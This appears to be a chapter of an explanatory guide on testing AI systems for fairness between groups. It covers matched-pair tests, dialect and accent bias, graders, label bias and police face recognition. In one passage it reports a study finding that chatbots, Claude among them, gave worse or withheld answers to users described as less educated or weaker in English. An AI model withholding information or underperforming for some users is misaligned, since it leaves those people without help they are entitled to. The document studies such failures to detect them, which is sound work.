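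A serious failure still ends use of the tool for the affected group immediately, whatever the running total. Meanwhile, the clinic keeps collecting recordings from patients aged 65 or over who use interpreters.

The row for updates requires the most work. Two clinicians have to check each of the 1,200 notes, which takes 200 hours in total if each spends five minutes per note. A clinic can't do this every month, so its contract should let it stay on a tested version and accept updates perhaps twice a year. If a security fix can't wait, the clinic can install it after the regression tests and an adaptive round. Clinicians would then check every note for the groups at greatest risk against the recording, and the clinic would finish the planned test within a fixed number of weeks.

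## Testing chatbots and other general-purpose models

A chatbot is harder to test than the speech-to-text tool, which does one job in a clinic that knows which patients booked an interpreter. People use the same language model to ask about a rash, write a résumé or dispute a fine, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Users rarely state their age, race or education, but the model can still respond to hints such as a name, a dialect, a spelling mistake or an accent. A tester therefore has to choose one use at a time and decide how each group will show in the input.

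### Users, people judged and people written about

A chatbot can fail the people who use it, the people it evaluates and the people it writes about. OpenAI's study of user names in ChatGPT, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), separates fairness to the user from fairness to people the model evaluates, such as job candidates. Most earlier research had looked at the people evaluated, though people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. The study focuses on differences in answer quality and differences that perpetuate harmful stereotypes. Across hundreds of millions of users, such differences can add up even if no single user could notice them.

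The people a model writes about may be neither users nor candidates. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports on stories about animals. A single story about a male fox is unobjectionable, and the shortage of female characters shows only when somebody counts the characters in many stories.

For a chatbot in a benefits office, the three populations need different measures:

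| Population | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A resident asks whether she can get help with her rent | Share of answers with a serious mistake |
| People judged | A caseworker asks whether a claimant's letter sounds honest | Difference in verdicts on matched letters |
| People written about | The office asks for sample stories for a leaflet | Who appears in the stories, and in which roles |

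A good result in one row is no evidence about the other two.

### Matched-pair tests

A matched-pair test gives a system two inputs that differ only in a trait of the person, and compares the outputs. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 500 benefits questions twice, once signed with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans. The chatbot gets both versions right in 430 pairs and both wrong in 30. In 28 pairs it gets only the "white" version right, and in 12 only the "Black" version. Its accuracy is 91.6% for one set of names and 88.4% for the other. Only the 40 pairs with different results help to show whether that gap is due to chance:

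z = (28 − 12) / √(28 + 12) = 2.5

This is significant at the 5% level. If the tester had used different questions for each set of names, the same accuracies would have given a z of 1.7, which is not significant. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) applied the method to dialect. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the speaker without mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up", and the standard American English version began "I am so happy".

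The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people, including those from the 1930s. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models about African Americans directly, the answers were much more positive. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained on human feedback, the strongest associations were all positive when the prompt named the group and all negative when it showed only the dialect. A test that only inserted the word "Black" into prompts could therefore have missed the bias in both models.

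The dialect also affected decisions. Across 84 occupations, the models were less likely on average to match speakers of African American English to a job. The occupations they linked least with the dialect, such as professor and psychologist, required a degree, while those they linked most with it included cook and guard. In an invented murder trial, the models chose the death penalty more often for defendants whose statement was in African American English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

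Those models are now old, but the problem persists. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) interviews Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, who gave ten open-weight models the same sentences in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked the models to describe the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The study found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes, according to *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026).

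Ordinary tests of a model's output can detect this bias, although Abdullah argues that they will miss it because it lies in the probabilities the model gives to words. If a model has a 40% chance of calling a speaker of one dialect "reliable" and a 35% chance for a speaker of another, then in 1,000 randomly generated descriptions of each, the second speaker will be called "reliable" about 50 fewer times. A tester can find this gap by running each prompt many times. But if the product always picks the most probable word, the descriptions may be identical. Probabilities are a sensitive way to look for bias, but the pass mark should apply to what the product does at its real settings.

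### One changed word in an emergency department

Matched pairs can also reveal a difference that does not show up in accuracy by group. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's stated race. They gave the cases to teams of five copies of one model, which answered separately, discussed the case for two rounds and produced a joint decision. The study covered five models and four arrangements of who could read whose answers, making 20 kinds of team.

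Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" changed the urgency rating on a five-level scale in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons. Some of these changes are noise, because the models ran at a setting that lets answers vary from one run to the next. The direction of the changes is better evidence of an effect. Mistral, the model with the most changes, rated the Black version as more urgent 127 times and the White version as more urgent 26 times. Noise alone would have split the changes about evenly.

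The gap kept the same direction in the joint decisions of all 20 kinds of team. It averaged between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level, equivalent to moving at most 7 patients in 100 up one level. Each model was about equally accurate for the two versions, so a test of accuracy by race would not have revealed the gap. The consistency across teams is limited evidence, because every team saw the same 120 cases and Wang and colleagues report no significance tests for the gaps.

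They also tried to remove the gap. Adding an instruction to be fair at the final step changed it by at most about 0.02, as did removing every mention of race just before that step. By then, race had already affected the urgency levels and test orders that the models passed on. Asking each copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 teams. In a further run, the models also explained their answers. None of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

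Leaving race out of the text from the start makes the gap zero by definition, and it barely affected accuracy. But real records can still contain other clues to a patient's race. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy a different version of the patient. When every copy could read all the others' answers, this reduced the gap between the copies that saw a Black patient and those that saw a white one by 67% to 94%. Whichever remedy a hospital chooses, it should run both versions of a case through the whole system, because testing each model alone doesn't show what the team will decide.

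Matched pairs are limited because real people differ in more than one word. A name can suggest age or social class as well as race, and people from two groups may ask different questions. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also compared unrelated texts by speakers of the two dialects. This comparison was less strict but more realistic, and the results were much the same. A tester who gets different results from the two methods should look at what the groups write about.

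### Inputs from real speakers

Recordings and messages from real people include features that a tester would not think to imitate. This matters most for voice, where a chatbot may use a speech recogniser before the language model sees anything. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares recognisers on Common Voice, a public collection of recordings. These are the word error rates for two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser:

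| Accent | Whisper medium | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Australian | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| US | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| English | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| African | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| Indian | 13.2% | 19.0% |

Replacing the medium version with the large one would improve the service for four groups and worsen it for the other two. Speakers with Indian accents may have had poorer microphones or harder sentences, so we can't tell from the recordings alone why their error rate is higher. But the microphones can't be the reason it rose by nearly six points when only the recogniser changed.

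*VIBE* (2026) uses real recordings and open-ended tasks to test newer models that process sound directly. Answers varied most with the speaker's accent when the models gave advice, and least when they reviewed a job candidate. The researchers repeated the test on a second collection of recordings, with different sentences and different first languages. The models ranked similarly for bias, with a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order. The first collection used a single paragraph, so the repeat makes it less likely that the paragraph's wording produced the result. But the second collection had only 24 speakers, too few to represent everyone with a given accent.

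*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) seems to point the other way. It found that nine audio models were fairly robust to a speaker's accent and gender on multiple-choice questions, but more sensitive to the language and the order of the options. For one version of Mistral's Voxtral, reordering the options changed accuracy for American women's voices from 80.5% to 75.75%. With the order fixed, accuracy for American women, British men and women, and Indian men and women differed by less than two percentage points.

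The two findings are compatible, because a model that chooses between four letters has little room to give one speaker a shorter or vaguer answer. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) also found the bias in the helpfulness of the advice. In head-to-head comparisons, answers to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time and lost to answers for every other accent. On respectfulness, 88% of comparisons were ties. A polite chatbot can therefore give some people worse advice, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of an advice service.

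Voice conversion changes how a recording sounds but keeps its words, so testers can use it to build matched pairs from speech. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish and Klejch, 2026) tested six accents and two gender presentations. The combination of accent and gender affected how long the answers were and how well they fitted the request. Participants could also hear what happened to the same words in another voice, which encouraged them to see things from another person's perspective. Converted speech may lack a real speaker's grammar and hesitations, so it is best used alongside real recordings.

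Testers working in several languages face a similar choice between translated prompts, which are easy to compare, and prompts written by speakers of each language. In 2025 government AI institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's, used translated prompts to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They tested for privacy breaches, help with crime, infringement of intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). The safeguards were somewhat weaker overall in other languages than in English. Because the exercise concerned harmful requests, an office that wants to know whether its advice in Farsi is correct needs a separate test.

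### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with stated traits and talks to the system under test. It can ask follow-up questions and hold thousands of conversations at little cost.

The simplest test adds a short biography of the user to a question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) did this with factual questions. Every model did worse to some degree for users described as having less education, weaker English or both, and the largest drops were for those with both. Among users from outside the United States, the drop was much smaller for those with more formal education. Anthropic's model Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. These results show how the models responded to a description, but few people begin a conversation by stating their level of schooling, so a test also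 has to use messages written by people with less education or weaker English.

A model that plays the user may produce a caricature. When prompted to act as someone with little schooling, it may misspell words but explain its situation in perfect order. A real person with little schooling might spell well but leave out the fact that decides their claim.

To check a simulation, the tester can collect perhaps 50 real conversations from each group and compare them with simulated ones about the same problems. People from the group should judge whether the simulated messages are believable, and the failure rates in the real and simulated conversations should be similar. If the chatbot gives seriously wrong advice in 12% of real conversations but only 4% of simulated ones, the simulated users are too easy to help. Even a simulation that passes this check is better for finding failures than for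 showing that a system works.

### Checking an automated grader

Open-ended answers take a long time to mark by hand, so testers often use another language model to grade them. If that grader makes more mistakes in one language than in another, the results can show a false gap between the languages or hide a real one.

Suppose a chatbot's advice is right 90% of the time in both English and Somali. The grader wrongly fails 2% of correct answers in English and 12% in Somali, and it wrongly passes 10% of incorrect answers in both languages. The grader's errors alone then create a nine-point gap in measured accuracy, which is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 10% = 89.2% in English and 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 10% = 80.2% in Somali.

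Checking the grader takes human raters who know the subject and belong to the group, or at least speak its language or dialect well. They mark a random sample of answers for each group without seeing the grader's verdicts. The tester then calculates, separately for each group, how often the grader wrongly fails a good answer and wrongly passes a bad one, and corrects the measured accuracy:

corrected accuracy = (measured accuracy − wrong passes) / (1 − wrong fails − wrong passes)

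For Somali, this gives (0.802 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.10) = 90%. The correction depends on how accurately the sample measures the grader's errors. If 90% of 200 sampled answers are correct, only about 20 are wrong, so the raters should also mark extra answers that the grader failed, and the tester should weight the results to account for these additions.

A single figure for agreement between grader and humans isn't enough, because it averages across groups. If 95% of the answers are in English, the grader can agree with people 97% of the time overall and still be useless in Somali. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, 18 native or highly proficient English speakers ranked answers to speakers with different accents. The automated grader detected bias in the same direction, but the people were more sensitive to it. People with those accents might have noticed other faults.

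The grader also needs the right question. One that scores only politeness would have missed most of the bias in that study.

### How a fair score can precede an unfair decision

In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) argue that common tests can pass a model that leads to discrimination in use. Their main example is a model that summarises résumés for a hiring manager. They generated 250 résumés for a social work job and gave each one a typically white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name in turn. Five small models summarised every version.

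Scores on ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, differed by at most 0.02 across the four groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-2-7B had the best average score, so a company might well have chosen it. The researchers then used another language model as the hiring manager. Given Llama-2-7B's summaries, it invited white candidates about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic candidates with the same résumé. For Gemma-2-2B, whose ROUGE score was slightly lower, the largest gap was under two points.

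The measure was misleading for one pair of summaries from a third model. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" scored 0.42 and the one for "John Harris" 0.33, but John's was longer and more positive, and it described his interpersonal skills as "excellent". The simulated manager interviewed only John. Comparing the summaries' length, tone and mentions of qualities that matter in social work would have favoured Gemma-2-2B over Llama-2-7B.

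Three other experiments changed the conditions of the test:

- The researchers used seven different models to write 1,000 provocative questions each, and counted how often four chatbots replied with toxic text about women. Llama3-8B was the worst chatbot overall, but it looked the best when Mistral-7B wrote the questions.
- With a single question about gay people, Gemma-2-2B seemed more biased than Gemma-2-9B. When the question came after several exchanges about maths or health, the order was reversed.
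- The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 has a setting that users can change, which controls how closely it keeps to known images. At a low value, it sexualised women of four ethnic groups to a similar degree. At higher values, it sexualised Latina women far more than the others.

These experiments show that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do. Zollo and colleagues say that their hiring simulation isn't meant to be realistic, and a human manager might read the summaries differently. A five-point gap is only 12 or 13 of the 250 résumés. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and current ones might rank differently. But whichever model is used, a word-overlap score can't detect that a summary has left out a candidate's best quality if the rest of the wording matches.

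The same caution applies to system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. A buyer should check which population each result concerns, because a low score for stereotyping is weak evidence that the model gives users good advice. Accuracy on an exam translated into Spanish doesn't show how a model answers someone who mixes Spanish and English. The developer may also have tested the model without the instructions, documents and settings that the buyer's product adds. A system card can help a buyer choose between models, but the buyer still has to test the finished product.

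### A test plan for benefits advice

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to tell residents which benefits they can claim, when the deadlines are and which documents they need. The test plan concentrates on users because the chatbot won't decide claims or assess anyone's honesty. The city chooses four groups of users: those who write fluent English, limited English, Spanish or Somali.

Benefits advisers write 400 scenarios and agree on the correct advice for each. For every scenario, one resident from each group asks the chatbot for help in their own words. Residents who read the scenario in English may copy its phrases, so the city explains it with pictures or through an interpreter. Each person asks about only one scenario, which keeps the results independent but requires 1,600 people. At $15 each, that costs $24,000.

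An answer fails if it tells an eligible person not to claim, gives a wrong deadline or leaves out a required document. A refusal also fails. If the resident leaves out a relevant fact, the chatbot must ask for it. Advisers who speak the resident's language mark every answer, which takes about 107 hours at four minutes per answer.

For each group, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval has to be below 5%. With 400 answers, that means 11 failures or fewer. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 2% has about an 89% chance of passing for any one group. The other tests support this one:

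| Test | Inputs | What the city does with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 400 real questions per group | Decides whether the chatbot passes for the group |
| Matched pairs | The same questions with different names | Investigates any gap |
| Simulated users | Longer conversations with changes of subject | Looks for failures to add to the next test |
| Trial in use | Residents who use the chatbot and then fill in a claim form | Checks whether they claim what they are entitled to |

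The city can use an automated grader to mark the simulated conversations once it has checked the grader in each language. The trial matters because correct advice doesn't help a resident who can't follow it. The city should compare the completed forms with those of similar residents who spoke to a human adviser.

Suppose the chatbot fails 8 times for fluent writers and 22 times for people with limited English. It passes for the fluent writers, but the result for the others is inconclusive because their failure rate is 5.5%, with an interval from 3.7% to 8.2%. Both groups asked about the same scenarios, so the city can also compare their answers in pairs. If both residents got a bad answer in 5 scenarios, only the resident with limited English did in 17, and only the fluent writer did in 3, then z = (17 − 3) / √(17 + 3) = 3.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

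The city could have an adviser check every answer that tells someone not to claim, whoever asked, and offer all users a call with a person. It can't switch the chatbot off only for people with limited English, because it doesn't know who they are and shouldn't guess from their spelling. The checks and calls would not catch wrong deadlines or missing documents. If those made up many of the 22 failures, the city should use the chatbot only as a drafting tool for its advisers until a new version passes.

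## Working out what a difference between groups means

When a gap between groups is too large to be due to chance, the tester has to find its cause, because different causes need different remedies. The model may work worse for one group, or that group may have harder cases. The recorded answers may be wrong more often for one group, or people from the two groups may have ended up in the dataset in different ways.

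Suppose a model that reads scans is right about 95% of clear cases and 70% of borderline ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. In group A, 80% of the cases are clear, but in group B only 40% are. The model's accuracy is then

group A: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

group B: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

To check whether the mix of cases explains the gap, the tester can reweight the results so that both groups have the same mix. With 60% clear cases in each, both groups score 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%, and the gap disappears.

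Group B may still be worse served. The model misreads 200 of every 1,000 cases in group B and 100 of every 1,000 in group A, and it would fall short of a minimum accuracy of 85% for group B whatever the reason. The reason so many of group B's cases are borderline also matters. Perhaps their hospital has an old scanner that produces blurry images, in which case a new scanner might help them more than a new model. Or perhaps the developers trained the model mostly on clear cases, which would be a fault in the model even though it treats borderline cases from both groups alike. The tester should therefore report the original figures beside the reweighted ones.

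### Why even the best predictor can show a gap

Better training can't always close such a gap. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) studies the best possible predictor, which gives each person the true probability of the outcome for people with the same inputs. If that probability is p, a yes-or-no prediction is right at most a fraction max(p, 1 − p) of the time. Suppose the chance of disease is 5% or 95% in the clear cases and 30% or 70% in the borderline ones. No model that sees only these scans can be right more than 95% of the time on the clear cases or 70% on the borderline ones, so the gap between groups A and B would remain even with unlimited training data.

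Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to work out when to expect a gap. The inputs may cause the outcome, as smoking causes disease, or the outcome may cause the inputs, as disease changes a scan. In each case, groups can differ in two basic ways:

| Name | Direction | What differs between groups | What stays the same | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
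| Covariate shift | Inputs cause outcome | The mix of inputs, such as age | The risk for given inputs | The inputs |
| Outcome shift | Inputs cause outcome | The risk for given inputs, perhaps because of unrecorded pollution | The mix of inputs | Neither inputs nor outcome alone |
| Label shift | Outcome causes inputs | How common the disease is | How the disease looks | The outcome |
| Presentation shift | Outcome causes inputs | How the disease looks | How common the disease is | Neither inputs nor outcome alone |

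The last column applies to models that don't use group membership as an input. Real data can also combine these differences.

The opening example is a covariate shift. For a label shift, suppose a disease affects 50% of group A and 10% of group B but looks the same on scans from both groups. A model that detects the disease in 80% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones classifies 85% of group A and 89% of group B correctly. Its accuracy differs between the groups even though its error rates for sick and healthy patients are the same in both. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, illustrate a presentation shift. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that their accuracy varies with skin characteristics, so the same oxygen level can produce different readings.

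### Weighted evaluation

Weighted evaluation turns the reweighting in the opening example into a general test. The tester picks a control variable V, which can be the inputs, the outcome or the model's score, and gives everyone in the test set a weight proportional to

P(group g | V)

People who resemble members of group g count for more, so the weighted population has the same mix of V as the group. The tester then calculates

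T = (group's own performance) − (weighted performance of everyone)

If T is close to zero, differences in V can account for the group's result.

With 1,000 patients in each group, the test set has 1,200 clear cases, 400 of them from group B, and 800 borderline cases, 600 of them from group B. The weights for group B are therefore 1/3 for clear cases and 3/4 for borderline cases. In the weighted population, 40% of cases are clear, accuracy is 80%, and T is zero.

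Now suppose the model is right about only 60% of group B's borderline cases. Group B's accuracy falls to 74%, and the weighted figure for everyone falls to 75.5%, so T is −1.5 points. T is small because group B supplies three-quarters of the borderline cases in the comparison. Reweighting group A alone to match group B gives 80%, six points above group B's accuracy. This direct comparison is easier to interpret, but Pfohl and colleagues warn that it can be unstable when few people in one group resemble those in the other, because those few get very large weights.

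Testing whether T differs from zero is a conditional independence test, which checks whether group membership still matters once V is known. If V is the model's inputs and the model doesn't use group membership, the test checks whether people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in every group. If they don't, something outside the model's inputs affects the outcome. If V is the score, the test checks whether a given score goes with the same outcome rate in every group.

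A bad model can pass these tests. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership will have a T of zero after controlling for the inputs, even if its developers neglected the cases that are common in group B. The test also can't separate the causes if the inputs reveal the group, for example because each hospital treats only one group and its scanner leaves a recognisable mark. To find a neglected kind of case, the tester has to measure accuracy on each kind of case and check whether more training or better inputs improve it.

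Pfohl and colleagues checked their theory on simulated people, using 50,000 to train models for each kind of difference and 20,000 to test them. Controlling for the inputs explained the gap only under covariate shift or when the inputs revealed the group. Controlling for the outcome explained it only under label shift, and only when the model didn't use group membership. Adding group membership as an input improved predictions, except where the theory implied it wouldn't.

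They then used census records from California. Inputs such as age, education and occupation explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups for a model that predicts who earns over $50,000. The inputs generally didn't explain much of the difference for a model that predicts which people on low incomes have public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity improved that model's predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that unrecorded factors affect who has insurance, but nobody knows the true causal graph for these data.

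### When the records leave people out

Both breakdowns by group and weighted evaluations can fail if the chance of entering the data depends on the outcome. Suppose two patients, one from each group, have the same inputs and a true risk of 50%. The records include 80% of healthy people from both groups, but 50% of sick people from group A and 25% of sick people from group B. Pfohl and colleagues used these rates in one of their simulations. Among the recorded people who resemble these patients, the share who are sick is

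group A: 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 38%

group B: 0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 24%

A model that fits the records perfectly for each group would give the patients risks of 38% and 24%, and both figures would pass a check against the same records. The tester can't detect the error without outside evidence about who is missing from the records, such as follow-up of people who never got a diagnosis.

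Missing people cause fewer problems if whether someone is in the data depends only on information the model uses. If a hospital scans fewer people from group B but chooses them entirely by recorded symptoms, a model that uses those symptoms can still estimate risk correctly for the people the hospital didn't scan. Its average accuracy may be different for them, though, because the mix of cases is different.

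### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Pfohl and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that accurate predictions of the recorded outcome serve each group's interests. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a case where this assumption failed. US health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The algorithm gives each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

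The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score. These measures of severity matter because a count of diagnoses depends partly on who gets to see a doctor. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

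The algorithm didn't use race. The problem was that its developers had used the cost of a patient's care in the following year as its label, the outcome it was trained to predict. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. Patients who can't get care cost little, however sick they are, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' needs. The algorithm would have passed a disaggregated evaluation that used cost as the correct answer.

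To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different outcomes. These are the results for the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk under each model:

| Outcome predicted | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
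| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubled, while the other columns changed much less. Human review had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

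The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the label to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

When a label is biased, adding inputs can also make a model worse at predicting what the label stands for. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since police there catch a larger share of them. But a model trained to predict arrests will give that person the higher risk score, because they are more likely to be arrested again. Leaving out the neighbourhood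 makes the model worse at predicting arrests but can make it better at predicting crime.

The same researchers trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used every available input, and the other left out past costs and demographic traits. At every programme size, the second model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. Before adding inputs to close a gap, a tester should therefore check the label, for example by having clinicians assess the actual needs of a random sample from each group.

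### Why a score can't be fair in every sense

Even with correct labels, two common standards of fairness usually conflict. One is calibration, which here means that a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in every group. The other is equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. The conflict became well known through COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. As Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) describe in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, ProPublica accused the tool of racial discrimination because its error rates were unequal, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was calibrated.

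Here is an invented tool that gives each of 1,000 people in two groups a high or a low score. In both groups, 60% of those with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500 | 200 |
| Low scores | 500 | 800 |
| People who reoffend | 400 | 280 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 600 = 33% | 80 / 720 = 11% |
| False negative rate | 100 / 400 = 25% | 160 / 280 = 57% |

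The scores mean the same in both groups, but someone in group A who won't reoffend is three times as likely to get a high score. The definitions of the rates make this unavoidable:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend, and v is the share of people with high scores who reoffend. If v is the same in both groups but p differs, the two error rates can't both match across groups unless the tool makes no false positives or finds no reoffenders. Requiring equal error rates can instead make v differ. In the label-shift example, the model had the same error rates in both groups, but 89% of the people it flagged in group A were sick, compared with 47% in group B.

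A test plan should not require both false positive rates and calibration to be exactly equal across groups. If a high score leads to detention, the tester should set the pass mark on the false positive rate, because it measures how often the tool puts someone who wouldn't reoffend at risk of jail. If a doctor uses a score to discuss risks with a patient, calibration matters more. The tester can still report the other measure, but neither corrects a biased label.

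### Choosing a response to a failed test

Once the operator has stopped using the system wherever a failure could cause serious harm, the longer-term response depends on what the tester finds:

| Response | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Collect more data | The labels are sound, and accuracy for the group keeps rising as its training data grow |
| Repair the model | The label is wrong, an important input is missing, or the model does worse for the group on comparable cases |
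| Change the threshold | On new cases, one threshold meets the pass marks for both kinds of error in every group |
| Restrict the use | Staff can recognise the failing cases beforehand, and the people affected will get an adequate alternative |
| Withhold the system | Errors cause serious harm and none of the other responses has worked, or the use would be harmful even without errors |

To find out whether more data would help, the developer can retrain the model with a quarter, half and all of the group's data. If the group's error rate falls from 18% to 15% to 12%, collecting more is worthwhile. If it stays at 18%, more data of the same kind probably won't help.

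*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool that makes a similar comparison with a small sample. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct cases from each group, then uses the learning curve to estimate how many cases the group needs. On 1,024 patients from the care-management data, its estimates for Black and white high-risk patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when the label was active chronic conditions. On chest X-rays, using the tool to decide whose data to collect reduced the gaps in AUC by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The tool can compare only labels that have already been recorded, so it can't replace asking clinicians what the label should measure.

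Changing the threshold is easy, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing another. When the British police raised theirs, they got fewer leads. Using different thresholds for different groups can equalise an error rate, but then two people with the same risk may get different decisions, which may be illegal. As with any change that narrows a gap, the developer has to check that the gap hasn't narrowed only because one group is worse off.

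The hospital could send every borderline scan to a radiologist and use the scan-reading model only for the rest. The model would then read 95% of its scans correctly in each group. This works only if the hospital can recognise a borderline scan without knowing the diagnosis. The hospital would also be sending 60% of group B's patients to a radiologist, compared with 20% of group A's, so it would need enough radiologists to keep group B from waiting longer. Meanwhile, it could replace the old scanner.

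### Can equal accuracy justify a harmful use?

A system can pass for every group and still be used in a way that harms people. Police face recognition is the most disputed example. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it helps British police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. If that is right, withholding it would also harm people, including victims in the groups the software has served worst. Witnesses and officers misidentify people too. Better accuracy would matter most to the people the software now misidentifies. According to the news story in the AI Incident Database, the old police database algorithm, at a low setting, had a false positive rate of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

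To address the remaining concerns, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a law that sets out who may use the technology and creates an independent body with powers to enforce standards. It reports public support for a specific law but differing views on its contents.

Critics reply that accuracy is only part of the problem, because police can expose one group to far more errors by scanning it more often, even when error rates are equal. Suppose live face recognition produces a false alert in 1 of every 1,000 scans, whatever the person's group. If cameras scan each resident of one district 50 times a year and each resident of another 5 times, they will produce 50 false alerts a year per 1,000 residents in the first district and 5 in the second.

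Officers can also misuse an accurate result. *Bot Mutiny's UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a report by the police inspectorate on searches of stored photographs. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Inspectors also found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. A more accurate algorithm would make it easier to find the people in those photographs, who shouldn't have been in the database.

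Some objections get stronger as the software improves. A system that never makes a mistake could identify everyone at a demonstration, which might deter people from attending. Sampson (2026), in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, argues that the more police can do with biometrics, the more they must assure the public about what they are not doing. Kusner and Loftus similarly argue in a 2020 *Nature* article that a more accurate predictive policing model wouldn't solve many of the ethical problems.

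The critics are right that equal accuracy can't justify a use on its own. It removes the objection that a system makes more mistakes about some people than others, but not objections to the system's purpose. A useful check is to ask whether the use would be acceptable if the system made no errors. Many people would accept a search for a burglary suspect, with legal limits on whose photographs police may keep, and error rates by group are then essential evidence. Far fewer would accept the routine identification of peaceful protesters, however accurate the system. Whoever commissions a test should settle with the people affected whether the use is acceptable before paying to collect images of their faces.
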